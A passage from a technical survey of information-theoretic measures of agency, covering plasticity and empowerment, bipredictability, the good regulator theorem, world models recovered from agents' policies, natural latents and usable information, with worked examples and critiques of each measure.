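Write X[a:b] for the part of a sequence X from step a to step b, including both ends. Abel and colleagues' generalised directed information measures how much X[a:b] influences Y[c:d]:

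I(X[a:b] → Y[c:d]) = Σ I(X[a:m] ; Y[i] | X before step a, Y before step i)

Here i runs from the later of a and c up to d, and m is the earlier of b and i. Each term is the information that the chosen part of X, up to step m, gives about Y[i] beyond what the earlier part of X and all earlier symbols of Y give. The formula assumes that X[i] comes before Y[i]. If X[i] comes after Y[i], the term for Y[i] uses X only up to step i − 1. When both windows run from step 1 to step n, the result is Massey's directed information.

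Suppose the forager sees on day 1 which of two equally likely valleys, north or south, has ripe berries. It stays at home until day 5 and then sets out for that valley. The influence of day 1's observation on day 5's action is 1 bit, and that of the observations on days 2 to 4 is zero. Massey's measure, applied to all five days, also gives 1 bit but does not show which day's observation mattered.

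Conditioning on the part of X before step a removes some misleading correlations. For example, if a signal on day 1 determines both what the animal sees on day 3 and what it does on day 4, then without this conditioning the observation on day 3 would seem to influence the action on day 4.

Abel and colleagues also prove a conservation law. The information that two windows share, given everything before them, is the sum of the influence in each direction:

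I(X[a:b] ; Y[c:d] | X before step a, Y before step c) = I(X[a:b] → Y[c:d]) + I(Y[c:d] → X[a:b])

For the animal that follows its cue for 1,000 mornings, all 1,000 shared bits flow from cues to actions.

### Plasticity as the mirror of empowerment

Neuroscientists use the word "plasticity" for the capacity of experience to change neural circuits, and machine learning researchers study how neural networks lose the ability to adapt during long training. Abel and colleagues define plasticity through behaviour alone:

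plasticity = max over environments of I(O[a:b] → A[c:d])

The researcher chooses the set of environments, and if it has only one member, there is nothing to maximise. A forager that follows a cue equally likely to point left or right has a plasticity of 1 bit a morning, the most that two actions allow. An animal that always goes left, alternates sides or tosses a coin has zero plasticity.

This definition counts every reaction to an observation, whether or not the agent learns anything. An animal born with a fixed rule for following its cue has the same 1 bit as an animal that learned the rule. Choosing separate windows can reveal learning, as in the example of the two valleys, but can also miss it. Suppose the cue is either reliable or reversed for the animal's whole life, with equal probability, and the animal finds out which during its first 100 mornings. Those mornings determine whether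 it later follows the cue or goes against it. But they give no information about which side it will choose on any later morning, because that also depends on a new cue, so the measured plasticity from the first 100 mornings to later actions is zero.

The main result is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. Agents and environments have the same mathematical form, so the agent's observations can be treated as the environment's actions. I(O → A) then measures both how much the agent responds to the environment and how much the environment controls the agent. These equalities follow almost immediately from the definitions. They are useful because swapping the two sides turns any theorem about empowerment into a theorem about plasticity.

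Abel and colleagues illustrate this with two poker players, Alice and Bob, who are each other's environments. Alice's bets are Bob's observations, so her empowerment is his plasticity. Having more chips lets Alice choose among more bets, which raises the limit on how much she can influence Bob. If she can choose among eight bets, each one can carry up to 3 bits to him, and if she can afford only two, each can carry at most 1 bit. The measure does not show who benefits, because Bob may respond to Alice's bets by folding whenever he is beaten, which helps him, or by folding whenever she bluffs, which helps her.

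Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. By their result, the environment meets this condition whenever the agent does. This is reasonable for poker, where the environment includes other players, but it also means that a forest counts as an agent whenever a forager in it does.

### A limit on the sum of the two

For a particular agent in a particular environment, plasticity and empowerment over the same pair of windows have a joint limit:

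empowerment + plasticity ≤ the smaller of (number of actions × log₂ |A|) and (number of observations × log₂ |O|)

Here |A| and |O| are the numbers of possible actions and observations at each step. The limit follows from the conservation law, which makes the sum on the left equal to the information that the two windows share. This cannot exceed the entropy of either window, which is at most the window's length times the logarithm of the number of possible symbols. The length must count both ends of the window (b − a + 1 steps), or the limit for a single step would be zero.

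Abel and colleagues give the example of a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the room at one end, the lever has no effect and a coin toss decides whether the light is on. In the room at the other end, the lever controls the light completely, and the rooms between have intermediate degrees of control. The example can be reduced to one step, in which the mouse chooses "on" or "off" at random, looks at the light, and then makes a second choice that copies it.

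| Chance that the mouse's choice decides the light | Empowerment | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 1/2 | 0.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

When the mouse has control half the time, the light matches its first choice in 75% of cases. An observer who knows that choice still has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the light, so the mouse's influence on the light is 0.19 bits. The 0.81 bits are new information to the mouse, and its second choice can respond to them. When the mouse has full control, its second choice still copies the light, but the light only repeats its first choice. If the coin's bias changed over time, a mouse that stayed in the fully controlled room would never find out.

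Abel and colleagues call this a tension and suggest that designers of agents need to balance the two quantities. The limit is correct but is a weak reason to expect a trade-off in practice. If the room had a second light, so that the mouse controlled one and a coin toss decided the other, the mouse could have 1 bit of empowerment and 1 bit of plasticity, because the limit would rise to 2 bits. An agent that always goes left has neither, and could gain some of either without losing any of the other. The trade-off is strict only for agents that already exchange as much information as their actions and observations allow. Even those agents can alternate between responding and controlling, since the limit applies to one pair of windows at a time.

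The limit also uses the influence that a fixed policy has, whereas empowerment usually means the most influence that any policy could have. The forager could exert up to 0.531 bits of control each morning over whether it eats. But if it always follows its cue, its actions have no influence, because anyone who has seen the cue already knows where it will go. The same is true of every deterministic agent. Under the test proposed by Abel and colleagues, a chess program that always plays the same move in the same position is therefore an agent only if its empowerment includes what other policies could have done. Their definitions allow empowerment to be read either way.

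### Environments without chance

Swapping the agent and the environment gives the result that an agent has zero plasticity in every deterministic environment, which Abel and colleagues admit is puzzling at first. Earlier actions determine all the observations in such an environment, so the observations don't help predict the next action once those actions are known. By this definition, an animal learning its way around a maze with fixed walls has no plasticity, even though it learns from what it sees.

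Part of their reply is that the maze could not have been different, so the animal had no alternatives to respond to. If a single environment instead picks one of, say, 1,024 mazes at random when the animal is born, the animal's plasticity over its life can be as much as 10 bits. Adding more fixed mazes to the set of environments would leave its plasticity at zero, because the definition takes the maximum over the set and each fixed maze contributes zero.

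The other part of the reply is that a deterministic environment may look random to an agent with limited memory. An agent that remembers only its last five observations, for example, cannot reconstruct everything that has happened by step seven. Abel and colleagues propose measuring the influence of observations on the agent's internal state or choice of policy rather than on its actions. This can give a positive value if the agent sometimes acts at random. If the agent is deterministic too, someone who knew the rules of both agent and environment could calculate every internal state in advance, so all the Shannon entropies would still be zero. Counting the uncertainty that comes from forgetting requires the probabilities available to the agent, a difficulty that Shannon's machine for printing π also raised.

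### Maximising plasticity

Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, look for policies with high plasticity in small environments whose probabilities are known. A Bellman equation, a basic tool of reinforcement learning, defines the value of a situation as the immediate gain plus the discounted value of the situation that follows. In their version, the gain is the information that the next action a′ carries about the new state s′, given the previous state s and action a:

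V(s,a) = max over π of E[ log₂ ( π(a′|s,a,s′) / q(a′|s,a) ) + γ V(s′,a′) ]

Here γ is the discount, and q is the probability of a′ averaged over all the states that could have followed. An agent gains nothing if it responds to every new state with the same action, so the best action cannot be chosen for each state separately. With 4 actions and 10 possible new states, there are about a million combinations to compare. Lucas and Precup reduce the work by discarding combinations that cannot be best. They also prove that repeated updating converges to a unique solution and that a deterministic policy can achieve it.

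One of their tests is a road with five lanes. At each step the agent turns left, turns right or goes straight, and wind pushes it left, right or not at all with equal probability. Going straight in the middle lane can lead to three equally likely lanes, and responding to each with a different action gives 1.58 bits. In an outer lane, the edge blocks the wind's push in one direction, and the same calculation gives 0.92 bits. Accordingly, the computed values were lowest at the edges.

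In another test, the agent can enter a room where it controls its movements or a room where every action moves it to a random position. It chooses the random room, where it always has something new to react to. This is a poor policy for almost any purpose. Similarly, an agent that maximises only its empowerment may prefer a room full of light switches to one with food. Lucas and Precup start from the need to keep both plasticity and empowerment high enough, and propose combining the two with external reward.

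Their equation does not quite maximise the quantity that Abel and colleagues defined. In an environment with two states and two actions, policies with equal value under the equation had different directed information. The equation measures how surprising each action is given only the previous state and action, while directed information takes all earlier actions into account. The policy eventually reached 0.92 bits of plasticity and zero empowerment, the only empowerment a deterministic policy can have.

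### Predictive states and the meaning of an observation

Plasticity depends on what an agent does with its observations. In *Agentic Information Theory*, Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025) study what an agent can learn by observing its environment without ever acting on it. They use computational mechanics, a theory of the structure of random processes.

The theory groups together all pasts that give the same probabilities for every possible future. Each group is a predictive state, also called a causal state. An observer who knows the current predictive state can forecast as well as one who remembers the entire past. The states and the probabilities of moving between them form the smallest model that predicts optimally.

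One of Crutchfield and Jurgens's examples is a sequence of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in runs of even length. It has two predictive states. If the number of 1s since the last 0 is even, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the number is odd, the next symbol must be 1. Over a long sequence, the process spends two thirds of its time in the "even" state.

An observer who starts watching in the middle of a run does not know which state the process is in, but can hold a belief, which is a probability for each state. Researchers have found beliefs of this kind inside neural networks. The observer updates the belief by Bayes' rule after every symbol. The table shows these updates for an observer who sees 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0.

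| Symbol | Surprisal | Belief afterwards: even, odd | Degree of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 bits | 1/2, 1/2 | not yet defined |
| 1 | 0.42 bits | 2/3, 1/3 | not yet defined |
| 0 | 1.58 bits | 1, 0 | 0.58 bits |
| 1 | 1 bit | 0, 1 | 1.58 bits |
| 1 | 0 bits | 1, 0 | 0.58 bits |
| 0 | 1 bit | 1, 0 | 0.58 bits |

After seeing the first 0, the observer knows exactly which state the process is in. Crutchfield and Jurgens call the observer synchronised from then on. In this example, the probability that an observer is still unsure after 20 symbols is about one in a thousand.

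They define the meaning of an observation as the predictive state it puts the observer in, and its degree of meaning as the surprisal of that state, −log₂ of the share of time the process spends there. The fourth and fifth symbols are both 1, but the fourth means that another 1 must follow, and the fifth means that the run may now end. The fifth symbol is fully predictable but has 0.58 bits of meaning. Each toss of a fair coin has 1 bit of surprisal but no meaning, because the coin has only one predictive state.

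The average degree of meaning is the Shannon entropy of the predictive states, a quantity known as statistical complexity. For the sequence with even runs, it is 0.92 bits. Like sophistication, statistical complexity is low for both the simplest kind of perfect regularity and pure chance, but it describes a source with known probabilities rather than a single object.

Each column of numbers in the table is a random sequence, which Crutchfield and Jurgens call an information process. They prove that these sequences are stationary and ergodic if the environment is, provided that the observer is synchronised and has a fixed, correct model with finitely many states. Stationary means that the probabilities do not change over time, and ergodic means that an average over one long run equals the average over all possible runs. Such an observer can therefore average its surprisals over a single lifetime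 to get the true rate at which the environment produces new information, which is 2/3 of a bit per symbol in this example.

The proof treats the observer's state as a function of a limited stretch of the sequence. In the example, no fixed length is enough to determine the state, because a run of 1s can be arbitrarily long. The conclusion still holds, because a standard theorem about functions of the whole past covers this case. The more important restriction is that the theorem applies only once the observer is synchronised, so it doesn't cover an agent's first period in a new environment.

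An observer with a wrong model will sometimes see a symbol that the model rules out. When this happens, Crutchfield and Jurgens return the observer to its starting state of ignorance and give the symbol zero meaning and infinite surprisal. This choice is questionable because the symbol proves that the model is wrong, which may be the most important thing the observer can learn.

### Bipredictability

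Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, combine both directions of influence in one ratio. Let S be the state the agent perceives, A its action and S′ the state that follows. Bipredictability is

P = I(S,A ; S′) / ( H(S) + H(A) + H(S′) )

The numerator is at most H(S′) and at most H(S) + H(A), so P is at most 1/2. For a system without actions, the formula leaves out A.

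Hafez and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated double pendulum, a chaotic but deterministic system, and P averaged about 0.475. For 21 trained agents controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it averaged 0.33. They also report that P stays below the limit in conversations with language models. In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) argue that P is lower for agents because it falls whenever an agent's actions depend on its observations.

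This reduction occurs because H(S) + H(A) in the denominator counts information twice when the action repeats something the observation already contains. Suppose S is a random bit, the action copies it, and the next state copies the action. Each of the three has 1 bit of entropy, and the shared information is 1 bit, so P is exactly 1/3. This system makes no choices, so a value near 1/3 is not a distinctive sign of agency.

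Hafez and colleagues also measure an asymmetry between forward and backward prediction:

ΔH = H(S′|S,A) − H(S,A|S′)

The asymmetry ΔH was close to zero for the pendulum and −0.56 for the runners, which Hafez and colleagues interpret as another sign of agency. But the formula for ΔH simplifies to H(S′) − H(S,A). In a long recording, S and S′ are the same series shifted by one step, so their entropies are almost equal. ΔH is therefore close to zero for any system without actions, whatever its dynamics. For an agent, it is close to −H(A|S), where H(A|S) is the uncertainty that remains about the action once the state is known. Hafez and colleagues already require this uncertainty as a separate condition for agency, so the asymmetry adds almost nothing to that condition.

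There is a stronger case for using the measure as an alarm. Hafez and colleagues froze the 21 runners' policies and disturbed each runner in eight ways, for example by changing gravity or adding noise to its sensors. Their monitor raised an alarm when P, ΔH or either of the two conditional entropies moved more than three standard deviations from its normal value. They compared it with a monitor that applied the same rule to reward.

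| | Information monitor | Reward monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbances detected, out of 168 trials | 89.3% | 44.0% |
| Median delay before detection | 42 windows | 184 windows |

This comparison favours the information monitor because any of its four signals can cross a threshold, including by accident. P alone had a median delay of 74 windows, still less than half that of reward. This is reasonable evidence that changes in the pattern of states and actions can appear before performance drops, but it comes from one simulated body, and a simpler statistic of the same data might work as well.

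Hafez and colleagues define intelligence as agency plus the ability to learn, to monitor one's own P, and to change what one can perceive and do. They conclude that current AI systems have agency but not intelligence. This conclusion depends on accepting P as the quantity an intelligent system has to monitor.

### Influence without goals

None of these measures includes a goal. The table illustrates what this leaves out in the forager example, giving values per morning for five policies, using each policy's actual influence. For bipredictability, S is the cue and S′ is whether the animal finds food.

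| Policy | Mornings with food | Plasticity | Empowerment | Bipredictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the cue | 90% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 |
| Go against the cue | 10% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 |
| Follow the cue four times in five | 74% | 0.28 bits | 0.36 bits | 0.13 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 0 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.18 |
| Always go left | 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.27 |

The best and worst policies for finding food have the same bipredictability. It is highest for an animal that always goes left, because the cue then predicts whether the animal will eat. Hafez and colleagues define learning as an increase in I(S,A;S′). But I(S,A;S′) falls from 0.531 bits to zero when an animal that always goes left learns to follow its cue, even though it then eats on 90% of mornings instead of 50%.

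Crutchfield and Jurgens's definition of meaning also does not depend on what the agent needs. If each morning's cue is independent of the previous ones, the sequence of cues has one predictive state and no cue has any meaning. By Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition, the same cue carries 0.531 bits of semantic information, because the animal soon starves without it. Crutchfield and Jurgens plan to extend their theory to processes with inputs and outputs. The extended theory could describe how the cue predicts food, but a good prediction would count equally whether or not it helped the animal.

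Lucas and Precup's equation gives an agent only one aim, chosen by the designer, which is to be influenced more by its environment. Influence is better understood as something an agent needs to reach its goals. To find food on 90% of mornings, an animal needs at least 0.531 bits of information about where the food is. It can get that information only from its observations, so its plasticity must be at least 0.531 bits a morning.

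## What a successful agent must know about its world (1970–2025)

An animal needs information about where its food is each day, but it may know nothing about how its surroundings work. In 1970 two researchers in cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, made the stronger claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Their proof shows much less than that, and later researchers have looked for versions of the claim that hold.

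### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system and a regulator that together determine an outcome. One of their examples is a hunter who shoots at a passing pheasant. The bird and the gun belong to the system, and the regulator consists of the relevant variables in the hunter's brain. They call regulation successful when the Shannon entropy of the outcome is as low as possible. Their theorem is that the simplest of the most successful regulators responds to each state s of the system with a single action, so there is a function h with

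r = h(s)

To prove this, suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state with two actions that lead to different outcomes. Favoring the action whose outcome is already more common would make the outcomes more predictable, so the regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its action in a given state only if the outcome stays the same. It loses nothing by keeping one of those actions and dropping the others, which makes it deterministic.

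Conant and Ashby call h a model of the system, and write in their abstract that the regulator must be "isomorphic" with it. But h may assign the same action to every state. Suppose the forager can stay at home instead of going left or right, and the outcome is whether it eats. If it always stays at home, it never eats, so the entropy of the outcome is zero. Always staying at home is therefore an optimal regulator, although it carries no information about the food. Richens, Abel and colleagues also object in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the function can be constant, and they do not accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model.

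Conant and Ashby concluded that, to regulate successfully and efficiently, a brain must learn by forming models of its environment. Their proof supports only the much weaker conclusion that a regulator gains nothing by acting at random.

### How much uncertainty a controller can remove

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, connect the entropy of the outcome with the information the controller has. Let X be the state of the system before the controller acts, X′ the state afterwards, and C the state of the controller, which determines its action. Then

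H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

Here ΔH_open is the most entropy that any fixed action, chosen without observing the system, could remove from any initial distribution over the system's states. Feedback can therefore remove at most one extra bit of entropy for each bit of information the controller has about the system.

To see why, consider an observer who knows C and is therefore I(X;C) bits less uncertain about X. Knowing C also fixes the action, which can lower the uncertainty by at most another ΔH_open. An observer who doesn't know C is at least as uncertain about the final state, so the total reduction can't exceed I(X;C) + ΔH_open.

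Suppose the system is a random bit that the controller may flip or leave alone. Neither action changes the entropy, so ΔH_open is zero. The controller has a sensor that is right 90% of the time, and it flips the bit whenever the sensor reads 1. The bit then ends up as 0 in 90% of cases, with an entropy of 0.469 bits instead of 1. The sensor supplied 0.531 bits of information and the controller removed the same amount of entropy, so it meets the bound exactly. The same analysis applies to the forager if we treat its choice of side as the decision to flip and "food or no food" as the final bit.

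If the controller could reset the bit to 0 regardless of its value, it would remove the full bit of entropy without a sensor. How much information a controller needs therefore depends on which actions it can take. In a chaotic system, where small differences grow, it may need to keep gaining information. For example, if the range of possible positions doubles at every step under every available action, the controller must gain at least one bit per step to stop the range from growing.

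The bound does not require the controller to have a model of how the system behaves. A single wire from the sensor to the flipping mechanism would be enough to control the random bit. A longer treatment, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, compares this kind of analysis to Shannon's theory of channels without memory, and leaves for future work the study of controllers that remember, learn and adapt. The bound also does not depend on the goal of the control. A controller that flips the bit whenever the sensor reads 0 removes just as much entropy, but usually leaves the bit at 1 rather than 0.

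### The Algorithmic Regulator

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, restates Conant and Ashby's claim for individual objects, using Kolmogorov complexity in place of entropy. The world W and the regulator R are deterministic programs that exchange symbols for a fixed number of steps, with no outside influence. The world produces an output x, such as a record of a room's temperature. A second run, in which the regulator is switched off and sends only zeros, produces an output y. The regulator is good if it makes the output simpler, and its success is the difference

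Δ = K(y) − K(x)

Ruffini uses algorithmic mutual information to define an internal model. A regulator R contains a model of the world W if I(W:R) is greater than zero, up to a logarithmic term, meaning that the world can be described by a shorter program when the regulator's program is given. The definition doesn't require any part of the regulator to behave like the world.

The main inequality concerns the probability that a particular pair of programs produced x, starting from the universal prior:

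P(W,R | x) ≤ constant × 2^(I(W:R) − Δ)

The derivation has three steps. First, the two programs together can generate x, so by Bayes' rule the probability of the pair is about 2^(K(x) − K(W,R)). Second, K(W,R) equals K(W) + K(R) − I(W:R). Third, the world's program is enough to generate y, so K(W) is at least K(y) minus a constant. Combining these gives the exponent I(W:R) − Δ − K(R). Ruffini drops the K(R) term, since subtracting it can only make the probability smaller.

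The inequality limits the probability of each pair of regulator and world separately, and there may be a vast number of pairs. It therefore doesn't support Ruffini's conclusion that when Δ is large, the regulator and the world are exponentially unlikely to share little information. Suppose a machine prints a random string of a million digits unless someone holds down a switch, in which case it prints zeros. A regulator that just holds down the switch achieves a Δ of about a million bits. Its program is very short, and it can't share more information with the machine than its program contains. Each particular machine of this kind has a probability of roughly 2^−1,000,000, as the inequality requires. But there are 2^1,000,000 such machines, one for each string, and their combined probability does not shrink as Δ grows.

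Observing the random string y rules out all but one machine of this kind, but any other explanation of y must also include the string in the world's program. The short regulator therefore remains one of the most probable explanations. Ruffini acknowledges that simple output from one run does not prove that the regulator and the world share information, and offers the probabilistic argument to get around this problem, but the example suggests that the argument does not succeed.

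The definition requires little, as a simple on/off thermostat shows. The thermostat keeps a room's temperature in a regular cycle around the chosen value. The internal model principle, a theorem of control theory, states that under certain conditions perfect control requires the controller to contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances and target values. The thermostat contains no such copy and never holds the temperature exactly constant. Ruffini nevertheless credits it with a very compressed model, because its rule reflects, for example, the fact that heating raises the temperature. For such a simple device, the shared information may be only a few bits, less than the logarithmic allowance in the definition or the effect of changing the reference machine.

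### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues study an agent that can pursue many goals in the same environment, instead of a regulator with a single task. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with fixed probability P(s′|s,a), and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model is an estimate of these probabilities.

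A goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between several sequences. Each step requires the agent to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either immediately, at the next moment or eventually. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine by a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent must also be deterministic, but the definition makes no other assumption about how it works.

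The theorem is that anyone who knows such an agent's policy can calculate a world model from it. Suppose a robot can shake a tree, and each shake has a 70% chance of bringing down fruit. An observer who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a goal with two alternatives, both of which require it to shake the tree 100 times. The robot succeeds under the first if fruit falls at most k times, and under the second if fruit falls more than k times. It must commit to one alternative with its first action, which is different for each.

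The robot can't influence how often fruit falls, so it does best by choosing the more probable alternative. When k is 50 it chooses "more than 50", and when k is 90 it chooses "at most 90". The observer raises k from zero and finds that an ideal robot changes its choice at 70. Dividing by 100 gives the probability, 0.7. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result gives the whole world model. A less competent robot may choose wrongly when the alternatives are almost equally probable, which makes the point of change less exact. In general, if P is the true probability,

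error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Shaking the tree 100 times corresponds to a depth of 201. With a failure rate of 10%, the estimate of the 0.7 probability is wrong by at most 0.048 at that depth and 0.0048 at a depth of 20,001. Even with a failure rate of 90%, the maximum error is 0.145 at a depth of 201 and keeps falling as the depth increases, so long-term competence requires accurate knowledge even in an agent that usually fails. Rare events are an exception. If fruit fell only once in a thousand attempts, the maximum error at a depth of 201 would be more than three times the probability itself, so the robot might not know that fruit ever falls.

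Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model. The procedure of Richens and colleagues infers a world model from a policy and its goals, so the observer has to know what the agent is trying to do. If a robot always chose the less probable alternative, the observer could still work out the same number from its change of choice, but the theorem doesn't cover such a robot because it would fail too often at the goals it was given. If the observer assumes only that the agent is competent by the standards of its own world model, the procedure recovers the agent's beliefs, even if they are false.

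### Why immediate goals require no world model

The limit on the error becomes infinite when n is 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method can avoid this problem. If every goal has to be achieved by the next state, the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to achieve it. A robot that wants fruit now will shake the tree if this works 70% of the time and other actions 10%, but also if the figures are 7% and 1%, so nobody can recover the probabilities from its choices. The probabilities might even be the same for every action, since any policy would then be optimal.

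The forager that follows its cue every morning is an agent of this kind. It would behave the same way whether the cue was right on 60% or 99% of mornings. Longer goals reveal the difference because they can require the agent to compare the probability of one result with that of a series of others.

### An experiment with known world models

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The table gives the mean error of the recovered probabilities for some of these cases.

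| Maximum depth of the goals | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

More experience greatly reduced the error, but using deeper goals hardly helped when the agent had only 500 steps of experience. This is probably because deeper goals recover the agent's own world model more precisely, including its mistakes.

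All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked well when their average performance was good, which is evidence that it tolerates uneven competence. However, every agent in the test had an explicit world model and used it to plan. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from choices alone, but not that agents trained without an explicit model acquire one. The evidence here for that second claim is the theorem.

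The recovered model also leaves out some facts about causes. If two features always change together, the probabilities may not show which affects the other, and an agent can achieve its goals without knowing. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Adapting to new environments therefore requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

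### Natural latents

The theorem applies only when the agent can see the whole state of its environment. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent must know about hidden variables. Two agents could make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables, and one agent's variables might have no counterpart in the other's world model. In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell look for variables that avoid this problem.

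Suppose both agents give the same probabilities to two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. A hidden variable L is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- L accounts for everything the two sets have in common, so X₁ and X₂ are independent once L is known.
- Either set is enough to determine L without the other.

For example, suppose the forager's cue is either reliable or reversed for the animal's whole life. Let X₁ be the record of cues and food for the first 100 mornings and X₂ the record for the next 100. If an observer knows whether the cue is reliable or reversed, neither record helps to predict the other. The observer can also tell which it is from either record alone, with a negligible chance of error. The condition of the cue is therefore a natural latent, to a very good approximation. It would not be if each record covered only one morning, because an observer judging from a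 single success or failure would have a 10% chance of being wrong.

Now suppose the second agent uses a different hidden variable, M, which also accounts for everything the two records have in common. M must then determine L. Since L can be calculated from either record, any uncertainty about L that remained once M was known would be information that the records still shared:

H(L|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) = 0

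This applies the data processing inequality. M may contain extra details, such as the colour of the cue, but it can't leave out whether the cue is reliable. If M is also a natural latent, each variable determines the other, and the agents have the same concept under different names. *Natural Latents* presents the two conditions as necessary and sufficient for this kind of guarantee.

The result gives agents a basis for communication, because they can attach words to natural latents and know that a translation exists. They still have to learn which words refer to which variables. Wentworth and Lorell also expect systems with limited capacity to tend to represent natural latents, since a natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for what the observations share. This is an intuition, not part of the theorem. An agent could still predict both records well by memorising a table of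 their joint probabilities, without a separate variable for the condition of the cue.

### Having information and being able to use it

Rodney Brooks, a robotics researcher, argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not require explicit representations. Richens and colleagues take their theorem to show that any general agent must learn a world model. Brooks could reply that the environment's probabilities may be deducible from an agent's policy even if the agent does not represent them anywhere. Richens and colleagues concede much of this point, saying they have proved that the model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it.

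Suppose the robot's stored list of answers for the tree reads "more than k" for every k below 70 and "at most k" for every k from 70 upwards. An observer can work out from the list that fruit falls 70% of the time. But if the robot's new goal is to get three pieces of fruit in five attempts or else go to another tree, the list has no entry for it. The robot has the information but cannot use it without doing the observer's calculation itself.

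This objection is strong against an agent that is competent only at the few goals the proof needs, but weaker against one that is competent at all goals up to a certain depth. The experiment's small environment has 100 combinations of state and action, and one step of a goal can specify any subset of them. There are about 2^100 subsets, far too many to list. An agent with ordinary memory that handled all of them would have to calculate its answers from something much shorter than a list. This need not be a table of probabilities, but the agent would have to be able to use it for many purposes.

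An observer in that environment can also recover the information with fairly few questions. Repeatedly halving the range of possible values of k finds each point of change in about seven questions for 100 attempts. With 20 states, 5 actions and 20 possible results, there are 2,000 probabilities, so about 14,000 questions are enough. But the number of probabilities grows quickly with the size of the environment. An environment described by 20 on/off features has about a million states, and with 5 actions it has more than five trillion probabilities.

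The objection is most damaging to Ruffini's definition, which puts no limit on the time needed to extract the information. Suppose the regulator's only record of the world is scrambled, like the forager's cues, and would take centuries to unscramble. If the scrambling rule is short, the regulator still contains an excellent model by Ruffini's definition, even though it can't unscramble the record in time to make a single prediction.

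## Information for observers with limited computation (2020–2026)

Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures place no limit on the observer's computing time, so they count information that a regulator has no time to decode. Since 2020, researchers have proposed measures that depend on what the observer can compute.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with the set of predictors that an observer is able to use. They call this set V a predictive family. Each predictor f takes some side information x and returns probabilities for an unknown y, and it can also make a prediction without side information. The observer's uncertainty is the average surprisal under the best predictor in the set:

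H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of E[ log₂ 1/f(y|x) ]

Usable information is the amount by which X reduces this uncertainty:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The set of predictors, V, must allow the observer to ignore X, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed amount of noise, usable information is proportional to the variance that the best regression explains.

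Suppose the forager sees two lamps, each on or off at random. The food is on the left when the lamps match and on the right when they differ, so the lamps together carry 1 bit about the food. But suppose the forager's predictors can only add up a weight for each lit lamp and convert the total into a probability. No choice of weights does better than guessing, so the usable information is zero. If the forager first works out whether the lamps match, the same kind of predictor can use the result to find the food every time, and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

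Processing can therefore increase usable information, which the data processing inequality rules out for mutual information. In Xu and colleagues' example, an encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, but a reader can use almost none of it before decryption. They describe decryption as creating usable information, in violation of the inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes the same effect as making existing information more usable, which does not violate the inequality. This second description seems better, because the two lamps determined where the food was before the animal compared them. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the distinction to neural networks, whose internal representations can contain a lot of information in a form that the next model cannot use.

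Usable information is also asymmetric. A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If V contains all fast programs, the input of such a function gives a lot of usable information about the output, but the output gives almost none about the input.

The corresponding quantity for a single case can be negative, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes. When the forager's cue points to the wrong side, the surprisal of the food's location rises from 1 bit to 3.32 bits, so the cue contributes −2.32 bits that morning.

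Usable information is easier to estimate in practice than mutual information. One common estimator of mutual information can't exceed the logarithm of the number of examples it compares at once, which is 10 bits for 1,024 examples. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error in estimating usable information if the predictors' log-probabilities are bounded. For typical predictive families, quadrupling the number of examples halves this limit, though richer families need more data.

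Finzi and colleagues raise two objections to usable information. First, the predictive family restricts which predictors the observer can run, but it does not account for the time needed to find the best one. Second, usable information depends only on how unpredictable the data remain, so it does not measure how much the observer had to learn to predict them.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

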